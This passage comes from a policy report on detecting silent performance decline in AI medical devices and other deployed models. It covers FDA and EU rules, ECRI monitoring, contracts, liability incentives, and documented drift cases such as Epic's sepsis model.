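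Recalls are stronger evidence than reports, because a recall means somebody has decided that the device needs correction or removal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance.

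About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, but that figure alone could mislead because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Using a method that allows for short follow-up, Lee and colleagues also estimated that 96.6% of devices were still free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had a first recall in their first year, compared with 1.6% a year in the next two years and 0.9% a year in the two after that.

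If drift caused most recalls, they would probably become more common as devices aged. The pattern instead suggests faults present at release, though it could also mean that companies seldom recall devices for slow decline because they seldom measure it. The study excluded software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it would miss any decline that a vendor found and quietly fixed.

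In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared recalls with earlier and later warnings. They searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for the names of 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device is working well.

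Reports do carry some information. Companies had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. But companies often announce corrections through European safety notices, so the notice and the recall may record the same decision.

### A second place to report AI errors

Clinicians can also report problems to an independent body. On 25 August 2026, the patient-safety non-profit ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI errors (ECRI, 2026). The free, confidential network has taken reports on medical devices since 1972. It now accepts any case in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or put care at risk, even if somebody caught the mistake in time. A nurse could use it to report a faulty AI scribe that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device.

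ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. If it identifies a safety risk, it issues a hazard report to manufacturers, care providers and regulators. The vendor of the sepsis alert would then no longer control whether its other 199 customers heard about a problem.

But the network can't compel anyone to report, and it still depends on people noticing errors. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey is too small to give national rates, but the 35% who were unsure suggest that a voluntary system will miss many errors because the people who see them can't recognize them.

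### What duties the FDA might set

On 30 September 2025, according to the law firm Covington, the FDA requested comment on monitoring. It asked which measures people use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look, and how they "define and respond to performance degradation". It also asked about barriers and incentives. It did not ask who should do the monitoring, and it said the request proposed no change in policy.

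Many respondents answered that question anyway. The table draws on MedTech Dive's reporting, RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, and the American Hospital Association's letter.

| Respondent | Who should monitor | What the FDA should do |
|---|---|---|
| AdvaMed, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association and Olympus | Manufacturers, through their existing quality systems | Create no separate framework for AI |
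| American Hospital Association | Vendors | Set standards for measures, thresholds and notices to users |
| American College of Surgeons | Vendors, not surgeons or other clinicians | Support monitoring after sale |
| Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and care providers | Depends on the risk | Require studies after sale for high-risk devices and less for low-risk tools |
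| Individual patient advocates | No single party | Make monitoring transparent, and count extra visits, delays and distress |

Device companies and hospitals disagreed about whether the FDA should add a duty to measure performance. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed to manufacturers' existing duties under the quality rules, which work well for faults that customers notice. AdvaMed warned that duplicate or prescriptive rules could harm safety and innovation. A single rule for every AI device would indeed waste effort on tools whose errors do little harm.

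The American Hospital Association's proposal also left a gap, because it asked the FDA to exempt administrative tools and clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians who can review its reasoning. Hospitals often build or adapt such tools, so the exemption would spare them as well as vendors. Neither MedTech Dive nor RAPS describes any respondent who wanted the FDA to measure performance itself.

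*FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation* (Edwards, 2026) describes a discussion paper that the FDA announced on 18 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. The discussion paper outlines a way to rate a device's risk on two axes and a form of testing before release that borrows from how physicians train and qualify. The comparison with physicians would also support checks after release, since hospitals keep reviewing doctors' work after they qualify.

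*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth group, told the FDA that manufacturers should be accountable. The group also supported predetermined change control plans and joint federal and state "sandboxes", in which companies can try products under supervision. Taylor reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the coming year. Like the agency's draft guidance on the whole life of AI devices, it would not be binding.

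Under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a marketed device, and such an order could cover drift. But this power applies only to some devices, such as those whose failure would probably cause serious harm. An order usually can't run for more than three years without the manufacturer's agreement. The expert group convened by the UK regulator thought that gradual drift might take five to ten years to show, so an order could end before the drift was detectable.

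Regulators could also make approval temporary. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would reverse the usual incentive, because a manufacturer that didn't measure its device's performance would lose the right to sell it.

British policy has moved in this direction. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 shifting oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use. He expects conditional authorisation and monitoring duties to help only if somebody enforces and funds the monitoring. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents as well as individual serious ones. This requirement is better suited to catching gradual decline than the American rules are, although somebody still has to notice the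 incidents. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that draft guidance in December 2026 limited five AI tools for prostate imaging to a two-year trial period in the NHS.

### What ECRI will build for the FDA

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. The FDA is now paying ECRI to look for performance declines in hospitals, whereas the FDA's reporting system relies on others to find them.

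ECRI will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group of US hospitals and analyse 12 months of their data. According to Yesil, it will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to a Taiwanese news report (康, 2026, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*). Regulators, manufacturers and hospitals will all be able to use the public dashboards.

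In laboratory tests, ECRI could run the same cases through the sepsis alert before and after an update, as the vendor can, to help determine whether a decline in performance came from the update or from a change in the hospitals.

According to Health Data Management, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no contract value, timetable or hospital names when he described the work in November. Later accounts give the recruitment deadline but not the devices or measures, and they don't say whether vendors must cooperate, whether the dashboards will name products, or how large a decline would lead the FDA to act. If ECRI starts collecting data only when recruitment closes, it won't have a full year's results before spring 2028.

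The choice of hospitals could matter more than the delay. Hospitals that volunteer will probably have data scientists and good records, and may already monitor their own tools. A clinic without data scientists or good records is less likely to join, and a decline in a tool's performance there is less likely to be detected any other way. ECRI could reduce this bias by paying small hospitals to take part or by extracting the data for them. Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure, not enforcement, so the FDA would have to use its existing powers if a dashboard showed a dangerous decline.

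### Could the FDA copy its drug-safety system?

The FDA already runs active surveillance for drugs through a system called Sentinel. Congress ordered the agency to build such a system in 2007, and Sentinel began full operation in 2016 after a pilot. Insurers and health systems keep their own patient records in a common format. To find out whether a drug causes bleeding, for example, the FDA sends the same program to each partner. The partners run it on their own records and return summary results, so the FDA doesn't need a central copy of everyone's medical history.

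Dabigatran, a blood thinner that reached the US market in 2010, shows what a regulator's own analysis can add to a reporting system. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding but couldn't tell from them whether the drug was more dangerous than warfarin, the older treatment. Doctors tend to report more problems with new drugs, and the reports didn't include how many patients had taken each drug without bleeding. The FDA used the Sentinel pilot to compare new users of both drugs and found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. A later FDA study of older Medicare patients did find more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran, but fewer strokes.

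A similar network could monitor the sepsis alert. The FDA would send every hospital a program that counted the sepsis cases the alert had found and missed, by month and software version, and the hospitals would return only the counts. They would all have to define sepsis the same way, because a hospital that used billing codes and one that used blood cultures would get different results even if the alert worked equally well in both. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that there are no standardised tools or datasets yet for monitoring AI after deployment.

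Sentinel also depends on records that the use of AI rarely produces. A pharmacy claim identifies the drug, the strength and the date, but a bill for a chest X-ray usually doesn't show whether software analyzed the image, which version was used or what the result was. Tablets of a given drug and strength are also much the same in every hospital, whereas two hospitals may run the same sepsis alert with different versions and thresholds. Sentinel can search for bleeding by its diagnostic codes, but finding a missed diagnosis requires comparing the software's output with what the patient turned out to have.

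Poor identification has already held back surveillance of ordinary medical devices. Congress ordered an active surveillance system in 2012, but a lack of funding and trouble tracking each patient's device identifiers delayed it, according to HealthLeaders. By 2024, the FDA and its partners had a network of 19 collaborators, mostly health systems, and had funded 21 pilot projects, The FDA Group reports. *FDA to create medical device surveillance program*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported a plan to start with two devices by December 2024 and add more each year for five years.

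Unlike a hip implant, AI software can log its own activity. If the FDA required every AI device to record its version, threshold, output and time of use in the patient's record, hospitals would have most of the data a Sentinel-style program needs. The rule would cost vendors little, though hospitals would still have to add the confirmed diagnosis.

### Cost, distance and delay

Paragon Health Institute reports that the FDA has acknowledged it lacks the resources to expand its surveillance much. The number of AI devices is also growing quickly. Lunde counted 1,357 by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026), and Yesil puts the total a year later at more than 1,600, an average rise of at least 20 a month.

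The FDA could, however, follow only the riskiest devices itself. If following one device hypothetically cost $500,000 a year, following all 1,600 would cost $800 million, but following the 40 riskiest would cost $20 million. The agency could order manufacturers to monitor the rest, and could audit a few of them each year. Patients would still pay through the price of devices, but every company would face the same cost.

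Distance from the data is harder to overcome. The FDA doesn't know that a hospital has opened a cancer ward, and it has no one on site to ask. It will miss the decline there if it looks only at pooled results, but checking each of the vendor's 200 customers separately will produce many false alarms. Under the earlier rule of investigating when an alert finds fewer than 75 of about 100 cases, chance alone would flag about 18 of the 200 hospitals every quarter. A regulator couldn't investigate them all, but it could ask each flagged hospital to check for local causes and send inspectors only where the result stayed low, which would still leave hospitals with much of the investigation of local declines.

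The record on speed is poor. Jaklevic (2024), in *FDA to launch ‘active’ monitoring system to improve medical device safety*, notes that the FDA was launching its device-monitoring system 12 years after Congress ordered it. Half of the recalls that Ren and colleagues studied came more than 15 months after authorisation. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved when their study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

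A regulator can warn other hospitals when an alert starts to perform worse at one of them, and it can do so before it has proved the cause. It doesn't need to act first, because the affected hospital can switch off its own alert the same day. If three hospitals had seen sensitivity fall after the same update, a provisional notice would let the others check their own results. Some notices would be wrong, though, and hospitals might switch off alerts that were working.

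Delay is a bigger obstacle for general-purpose models. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to another model after only eight weeks of general availability, so a study that needed 12 months of data would describe a model that was no longer available. But an independent tester can buy API access like any other customer, send the same questions every week and publish the scores, all without hospital records or legal powers. The tester could warn the firm with the triage tool that a model's answers had changed, but could tell whether the model had become worse at recognising an urgent message about chest pain only if the weekly questions included such messages.

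## The case for dividing the duty: EU law, contracts and liability

The outside tester of general-purpose models could test them more effectively if the triage firm told it which patient messages matter. Similarly, the sepsis vendor can run its old and new versions side by side but has no confirmed diagnoses to test them on, while the hospital has the diagnoses but not the old version. The argument for dividing the duty is that each party should be required to do the part it can already do and pass the result to whoever needs it next.

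Responding to drift can take work that no single party could do alone. Suppose the alert's sensitivity falls and the hospital sends the vendor its recent cases. The vendor runs the old version on them and rules out the update as the cause. The hospital then looks for a local cause and traces the fall to its cancer ward. The vendor warns its other customers with cancer wards, and the regulator checks that it has done so.

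In November 2026 the American Medical Association assigned separate responsibilities for clinical AI to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association argued that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. It represents physicians, whom patients would otherwise sue, so it has an interest in spreading the liability, but the argument about control holds anyway.

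### Why shared duties can leave nobody checking

The main objection is that each party may wait for another to act, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose checking the alert costs $50,000 a year, an undetected decline would cost the vendor and the hospital $200,000 each, and one party's check protects both. Each would prefer the other to pay. If both follow the same strategy, each skips the check with a probability of 25%, because the expected loss from skipping (25% of $200,000) then equals the cost of checking. Both skip 6.25% of the time. If a third party shares the duty on the same terms, each skips half the time, and the chance that nobody checks doubles to 12.5%.

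TRENDS Research cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small companies, monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Lack of money or staff could explain this just as well as waiting could.

The dilemma arises when several parties are responsible for the same task. It largely disappears if the vendor must test every update, the hospital must report every relevant change on its wards, and each has a deadline. The vendor then can't excuse an untested update by saying the hospital was also responsible for safety.

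### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The economics of law offers a rule for dividing the tasks. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider".

For a changed system, that is usually the vendor. Suppose testing an update costs the vendor $100,000, while each of its 200 customers could test it locally for $10,000. Together, the customers would spend $2 million, mostly repeating the same work.

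When the setting changes, the hospital can usually check for drift more cheaply than the vendor. A hospital that opens a cancer ward can test the alert on the new patients for $10,000. The vendor doesn't know which customer has changed, so it would have to test at all 200 customers, for $2 million.

Some cases don't follow this pattern. A new national definition of sepsis changes the setting at every hospital at once, so a single test by the vendor takes less work than 200 local ones. When a scanner maker changes its image processing, it can warn others most easily, though it is neither the developer nor the deployer of the AI system. A small hospital may have too few patients to test anything, but telling the vendor about a new ward takes only an email.

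The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows the cause of a decline. The vendor and the hospital may need to combine their evidence to find it, so a law has to assign the duty to investigate before the cause is known. It can do this by attaching duties to events that the parties can see. Whoever changes something must announce it, whoever holds the outcome data must measure outcomes at set intervals, and both must help investigate an unexplained decline.

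The law's initial choice of who holds the duty matters because negotiating 200 contracts is expensive and the patients who bear the harm take no part in the negotiations. If bargaining cost nothing, that choice would matter less, since a hospital with a legal duty to test updates could pay the vendor to do it.

### How the EU's AI Act divides the work

The AI Act's main monitoring duties cover only high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, recruitment and ranking emergency calls. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including many medical devices. The sepsis alert would probably fall under Annex I.

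Article 72 gives the larger task to the provider, meaning the developer, which must run a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, that system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the product's lifetime. This requires the provider to look for decline, which the US predetermined change control plan doesn't by itself require.

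Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, such as hospitals. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and inform the provider where relevant. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. It must also keep the input data relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls the data.

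These duties leave gaps. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so the vendor must collect evidence that the hospital has no clear duty to supply. The hospital's duty also depends on what the vendor writes in the instructions. If the instructions don't mention sensitivity, the hospital could argue that it had no duty to measure it. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, a minimum too short for studying a decline that takes years.

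The gap is wider for police systems. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* excludes law enforcement's sensitive operational data from the provider's monitoring, so the developer of a police system may never see the evidence that the system's performance has got worse.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, which are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the final deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware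 of the incident. It is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which is a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. A provider that lacks the full facts can file an incomplete report first.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a deployer that identifies a serious incident should inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. The Commission opened the draft to consultation in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025).

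### When the duties apply

The EU postponed much of this in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules that define high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems and the deployer's duties in Article 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products in Annex I, such as the sepsis alert. The legislators blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

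Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter and were not postponed. The start date for serious-incident reporting therefore remains 2 August 2026, while artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists the later dates for deployers. Read literally, the Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them and report incidents. But the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet, so it is hard to name a system these duties cover, and the duties will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

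Many systems will stay outside the Act for longer. If a vendor starts selling a design before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules will cover it only after a significant change. According to a recital, this exemption extends to later copies. A vendor that launched its sepsis alert in July 2028 could sell the same design to new hospitals in 2032 without having to monitor it under Article 72. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

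This exemption could discourage repairs. New patients in a cancer ward don't bring the alert under the Act, because they don't change its design, but retraining the model to serve them might. The vendor would have a reason to leave a declining model alone, as US manufacturers did before change control plans. EU device law reduces this problem for medical devices because it already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

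The amendments also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

### Must anyone report a slow decline?

A slow fall in accuracy doesn't by itself trigger Article 73. The European Commission, in its draft guidance, counts "significant drops in accuracy" among incidents and malfunctions, along with failures to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. But the provider has to report them only if one of the listed harms follows.

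As with US device reports, that connection is hard to prove when the decline shows up only in totals. Suppose software ranks emergency calls for a fire service that receives 400 calls a year about dangerous fires. The software used to give 80% of them top priority and now does so for 65%, so it misses 140 a year instead of 80. If one of those misses delays a fire engine and someone is injured, the chance that the decline was responsible is 60 in 140, or 43%. One test in the draft is whether the harm would probably not have occurred without the malfunction. None of the 140 missed calls would meet that test, although the decline caused 60 of them. The share of calls given top priority would have to fall below 60% before the decline was more likely than not to have caused any single miss.

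The provider might still have to report each serious injury that follows a missed call, even if the software has not become worse, because the Commission also lists misclassifications as incidents. An authority that received all these reports could notice the rise from year to year, provided somebody connected each injury to the software.

For medical devices, the AI Act limits incident reports to breaches of fundamental-rights law and leaves other harms to device law, which is stricter about gradual decline. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an incident includes any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device. It is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. A measured fall in a sepsis alert's sensitivity could therefore count as a serious incident even if no harmed patient can be identified. As in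 Great Britain, manufacturers must also report significant rises in less serious incidents if the rise could affect the device's balance of benefit and risk.

| Rule | Who reports | Does a slow decline with no identifiable victim count? | In practice from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider to authority | No, unless a listed harm follows | Probably December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer to provider or distributor, and to authority | Yes, if the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
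| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider to deployers, and to authority if there is a risk | Yes, if the system no longer meets the Act's requirements | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Medical Device Regulation, serious incidents | Manufacturer to authority | Probably, if the decline might lead to death or serious harm | Already in force |
| Medical Device Regulation, trend reports | Manufacturer to authority | Yes, if it causes a significant rise in less serious incidents | Already in force |

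In the EU, then, the sepsis vendor probably has to report a large measured decline today, whereas the supplier of the fire-service software doesn't.

### What a contract can add

Contracts can fill some of these gaps sooner than legislation can. The hospital trade press now covers vendors' obligations after launch. *'AI is a living organism'* (Dyrda, 2026) reports the views of the chief medical information officers at Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians. Few signed contracts are public, so it is hard to tell how often hospitals get the terms they want. For the sepsis alert, a hospital could ask for the following.

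| Clause | What the vendor and hospital would agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Performance reports | Every quarter, the vendor reports sensitivity and false alarms at this hospital and across all customers | The vendor is assessing its own product |
| Notice of updates | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of planned changes to the model, threshold or serving software, and a day's notice of urgent ones | It may not know about changes by its own suppliers |
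| Data sharing | The hospital supplies confirmed diagnoses, and the vendor supplies logs and reruns the old version on request | Preparing the data costs money and raises privacy questions |
| Exit rights | The hospital may leave without penalty, and take its data, if sensitivity stays too low | It may have no replacement ready |

The exit clause needs a threshold that chance won't often trigger. The contract could let the hospital leave only after two quarters in a row in which the alert found fewer than 75 of about 100 cases. One such quarter is enough to open an investigation under the hospital's rule, but chance would produce one about every three years. Chance would trigger the two-quarter clause less than 1% of the time in any given pair of quarters, while an alert whose sensitivity had fallen to 65% would trigger it about 96% of the time. Waiting for a second quarter would mean three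 more months with a bad alert, so the contract should let the hospital suspend use after the first.

Notice of changes can also stop partway down a supply chain. The firm that sells clinics the triage tool can promise to announce every change, but it learns of changes to the underlying model only if the AI lab tells it. Article 25 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amended article explicitly names AI models, and the European Union added fines for breaching it. If the triage tool counts as high-risk, the firm will have a legal basis for demanding notice of model changes, though the Act doesn't set a notice period.

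A contract can't relieve the hospital of its own obligations. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the health lawyer Alaap Shah argues that hospitals can't pass responsibility for AI to their vendors. A vendor's promise to compensate the hospital may be worth little, because software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability. A 20-bed hospital has much less bargaining power than a large health system, but small hospitals would have more if many of them insisted on the same standard contract.

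### How US banks treat bought models

Banks have a longer history of answering for models they buy. Under US guidance from 2011, a bank was expected to validate a vendor's model and monitor its results, much as it would for its own. A bank that bought a credit-scoring model couldn't blame the seller when the model stopped predicting who would default.

On 17 April 2026 the banking regulators replaced that guidance. The new version still covers validating vendor products, but according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which supervises national banks, had already said in 2025 that small community banks needn't validate their models every year. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors will criticise a bank when weak risk management is linked to unsafe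 practices or violations of law, but not for departing from the guidance alone.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems. The best-known American example of user responsibility therefore does not cover the models that suppliers change most often.

Banks also have advantages that hospitals lack. A bank learns from its own accounts which borrowers defaulted, it loses money when its model is wrong, and supervisors examine it regularly. A hospital may never learn that its alert missed a patient, and the patient bears most of the harm. The banking example supports making users answerable when they can measure a model's results and bear the losses from its mistakes. It gives less support for leaving a small hospital to monitor a purchased sepsis alert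 on its own.

### Liability for updates and for missing ones

The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts more of the cost of a decline in performance on the developer. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and certain other damage that their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. Member states have to write the directive into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the old rules.

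Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from something still under the manufacturer's control, including a software update or the lack of an update needed to maintain safety.

In the sepsis example, suppose the vendor ships an update that lowers risk scores, and a patient dies after the alert doesn't appear. The vendor can't escape liability by proving that the original version was safe. If the cancer ward caused the decline, the family could argue that the vendor should have supplied a retrained model. That claim is less certain, because the directive doesn't itself oblige manufacturers to issue updates, and a court would have to decide whether this one was necessary for safety and within the vendor's control. If the vendor had supplied the update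 and the hospital hadn't installed it, the vendor would have a good defence.

A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into use. Retraining a bought model on local patients' data might count as such a modification. Otherwise, patients who want to sue a hospital must generally rely on national law. The EU had planned a separate directive on liability for AI, but TRENDS Research notes that the proposal was withdrawn.

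The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor and the hospital can't use a contract to limit what a patient may claim under the directive.

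### Does liability reward looking for decline?

In principle, liability without fault gives vendors a reason to look for declines in performance. A vendor can be liable even if it didn't know about a decline, so the sooner it finds and fixes one, the fewer claims it faces. In practice, the vendor pays only for claims that people bring and win, and most patients failed by an alert whose performance has declined will never know it.

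Suppose a bad update seriously harms 20 patients a year, and the harm to each is valued at €500,000, or €10 million in total. If 2% of them win compensation, the vendor pays €200,000. A €1 million monitoring programme would catch the problem after three months, when it had harmed only five patients. The programme would prevent €7.5 million of harm but save the vendor just €150,000 in claims.

Announcing the decline makes the vendor worse off, because patients then know they may have a claim. If 20% of the five harmed patients won compensation, the vendor would expect to pay €500,000. The cost of monitoring would bring the total to €1.5 million, compared with €200,000 if the vendor neither monitored performance nor announced the decline. Lost customers would widen the difference.

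Hospitals have a similar problem. A hospital that measures a sensitivity of 65% might reasonably keep the alert on, because nurses would find even fewer cases without it. But a patient's lawyer could use its report in court to show that the hospital knew about the decline. A hospital that had never measured sensitivity would have no such report, though a court might find it negligent for failing to check. That risk grows as professional guidance makes monitoring a normal part of care.

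A penalty for failing to monitor could change the vendor's incentive. In the example, the vendor saves €1.3 million by neither monitoring for drift nor reporting it. If an authority caught one in four vendors that did this, the fine would have to exceed €5.2 million to make monitoring the cheaper choice. A smaller fine would work if inspections were more frequent.

The law can also reduce the legal risk of reporting. Under US rules, a device report to the FDA isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused harm, and a 2005 law shields certain reports to patient-safety organisations from use in lawsuits. Such protection should cover the act of reporting but leave patients free to prove the decline in performance from other records. Otherwise, a vendor could keep evidence out of lawsuits by reporting it.

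The disclosure rules in the Product Liability Directive leave vendors one incentive not to measure performance, because a court can hold withheld measurements against a vendor only if the vendor took them. Article 72 of the AI Act could remove this incentive, because a vendor without performance data might be in breach of its monitoring duty. The directive lets courts presume that a product is defective if it fails mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Courts have yet to decide whether a missing monitoring programme counts as such a failure.

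## Who noticed first: documented cases of silent degradation

Making a party responsible for detecting performance declines achieves little if that party is badly placed to notice them. Past incidents are the best evidence of who notices in practice. For each incident, the useful questions are what changed and when, who noticed, how long it took, and whom they told. The medical cases from before 2025 concern older software.

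### Epic's sepsis model: a weak tool and a sudden surge

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan documented two problems with the model, one of which was drift.

Epic's sepsis prediction model performed poorly from the start. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it in a 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the model's AUC as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

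The gap came mainly from how sepsis was defined. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. A hospital that compared each month's results with the previous month's would have found nothing wrong, because the model hadn't declined. Finding the weakness required a local test with an independent definition of sepsis.

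The second problem, the drift, came with COVID-19 in spring 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and after each hospital's first case. The share of patients for whom the model raised an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after. Part of this rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the number of alerts also rose, from 953 a day to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

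Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the hospital's AI committee took the model out of use because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The paper calls the alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

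A simple chart might have shown the problem slightly before the nurses noticed it. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts had stayed at 9% or 10% for two months, then reached 15% in the week that began 14 days after the first case. Someone who checked the figure weekly could have raised the question up to a week before Michigan paused the alerts. Neither publication mentions a warning to other hospitals that used the model, and the letter by Finlayson and colleagues appeared 15 months after the pause.

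Publicity also did little to stop hospitals using the weak original model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the second version performed better than the first at all four health systems studied, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Yet in August 2025, four years after the critical study, more than 100 organisations still used the original, and 95 used the new version.

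### Risk scores that go out of date

Nurses notice a flood of alerts, but a risk estimate that rises slowly over several years is much harder to see. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) measured this drift in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They used the records of patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 to build seven models that predicted which patients would suffer a sudden loss of kidney function in hospital. They then tested each model on patients from the following nine years.

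All seven models kept ranking patients about equally well, with an AUC of roughly 0.75 according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. But they overstated the risk. The share of patients who suffered the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period, so a model whose predictions still averaged 7.7% would have overstated the risk by about a quarter. The overstatement grew over time in the models that used regression, an older statistical method, and stayed small in those that used machine learning.

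These were research models, so the study can't show how long a hospital would have taken to notice. EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, became less accurate in a similar way. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its results on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the score predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. A hospital that judged its surgeons by comparing deaths with predictions would have seen them outperform the predictions by more each year, partly because the score was out of date.

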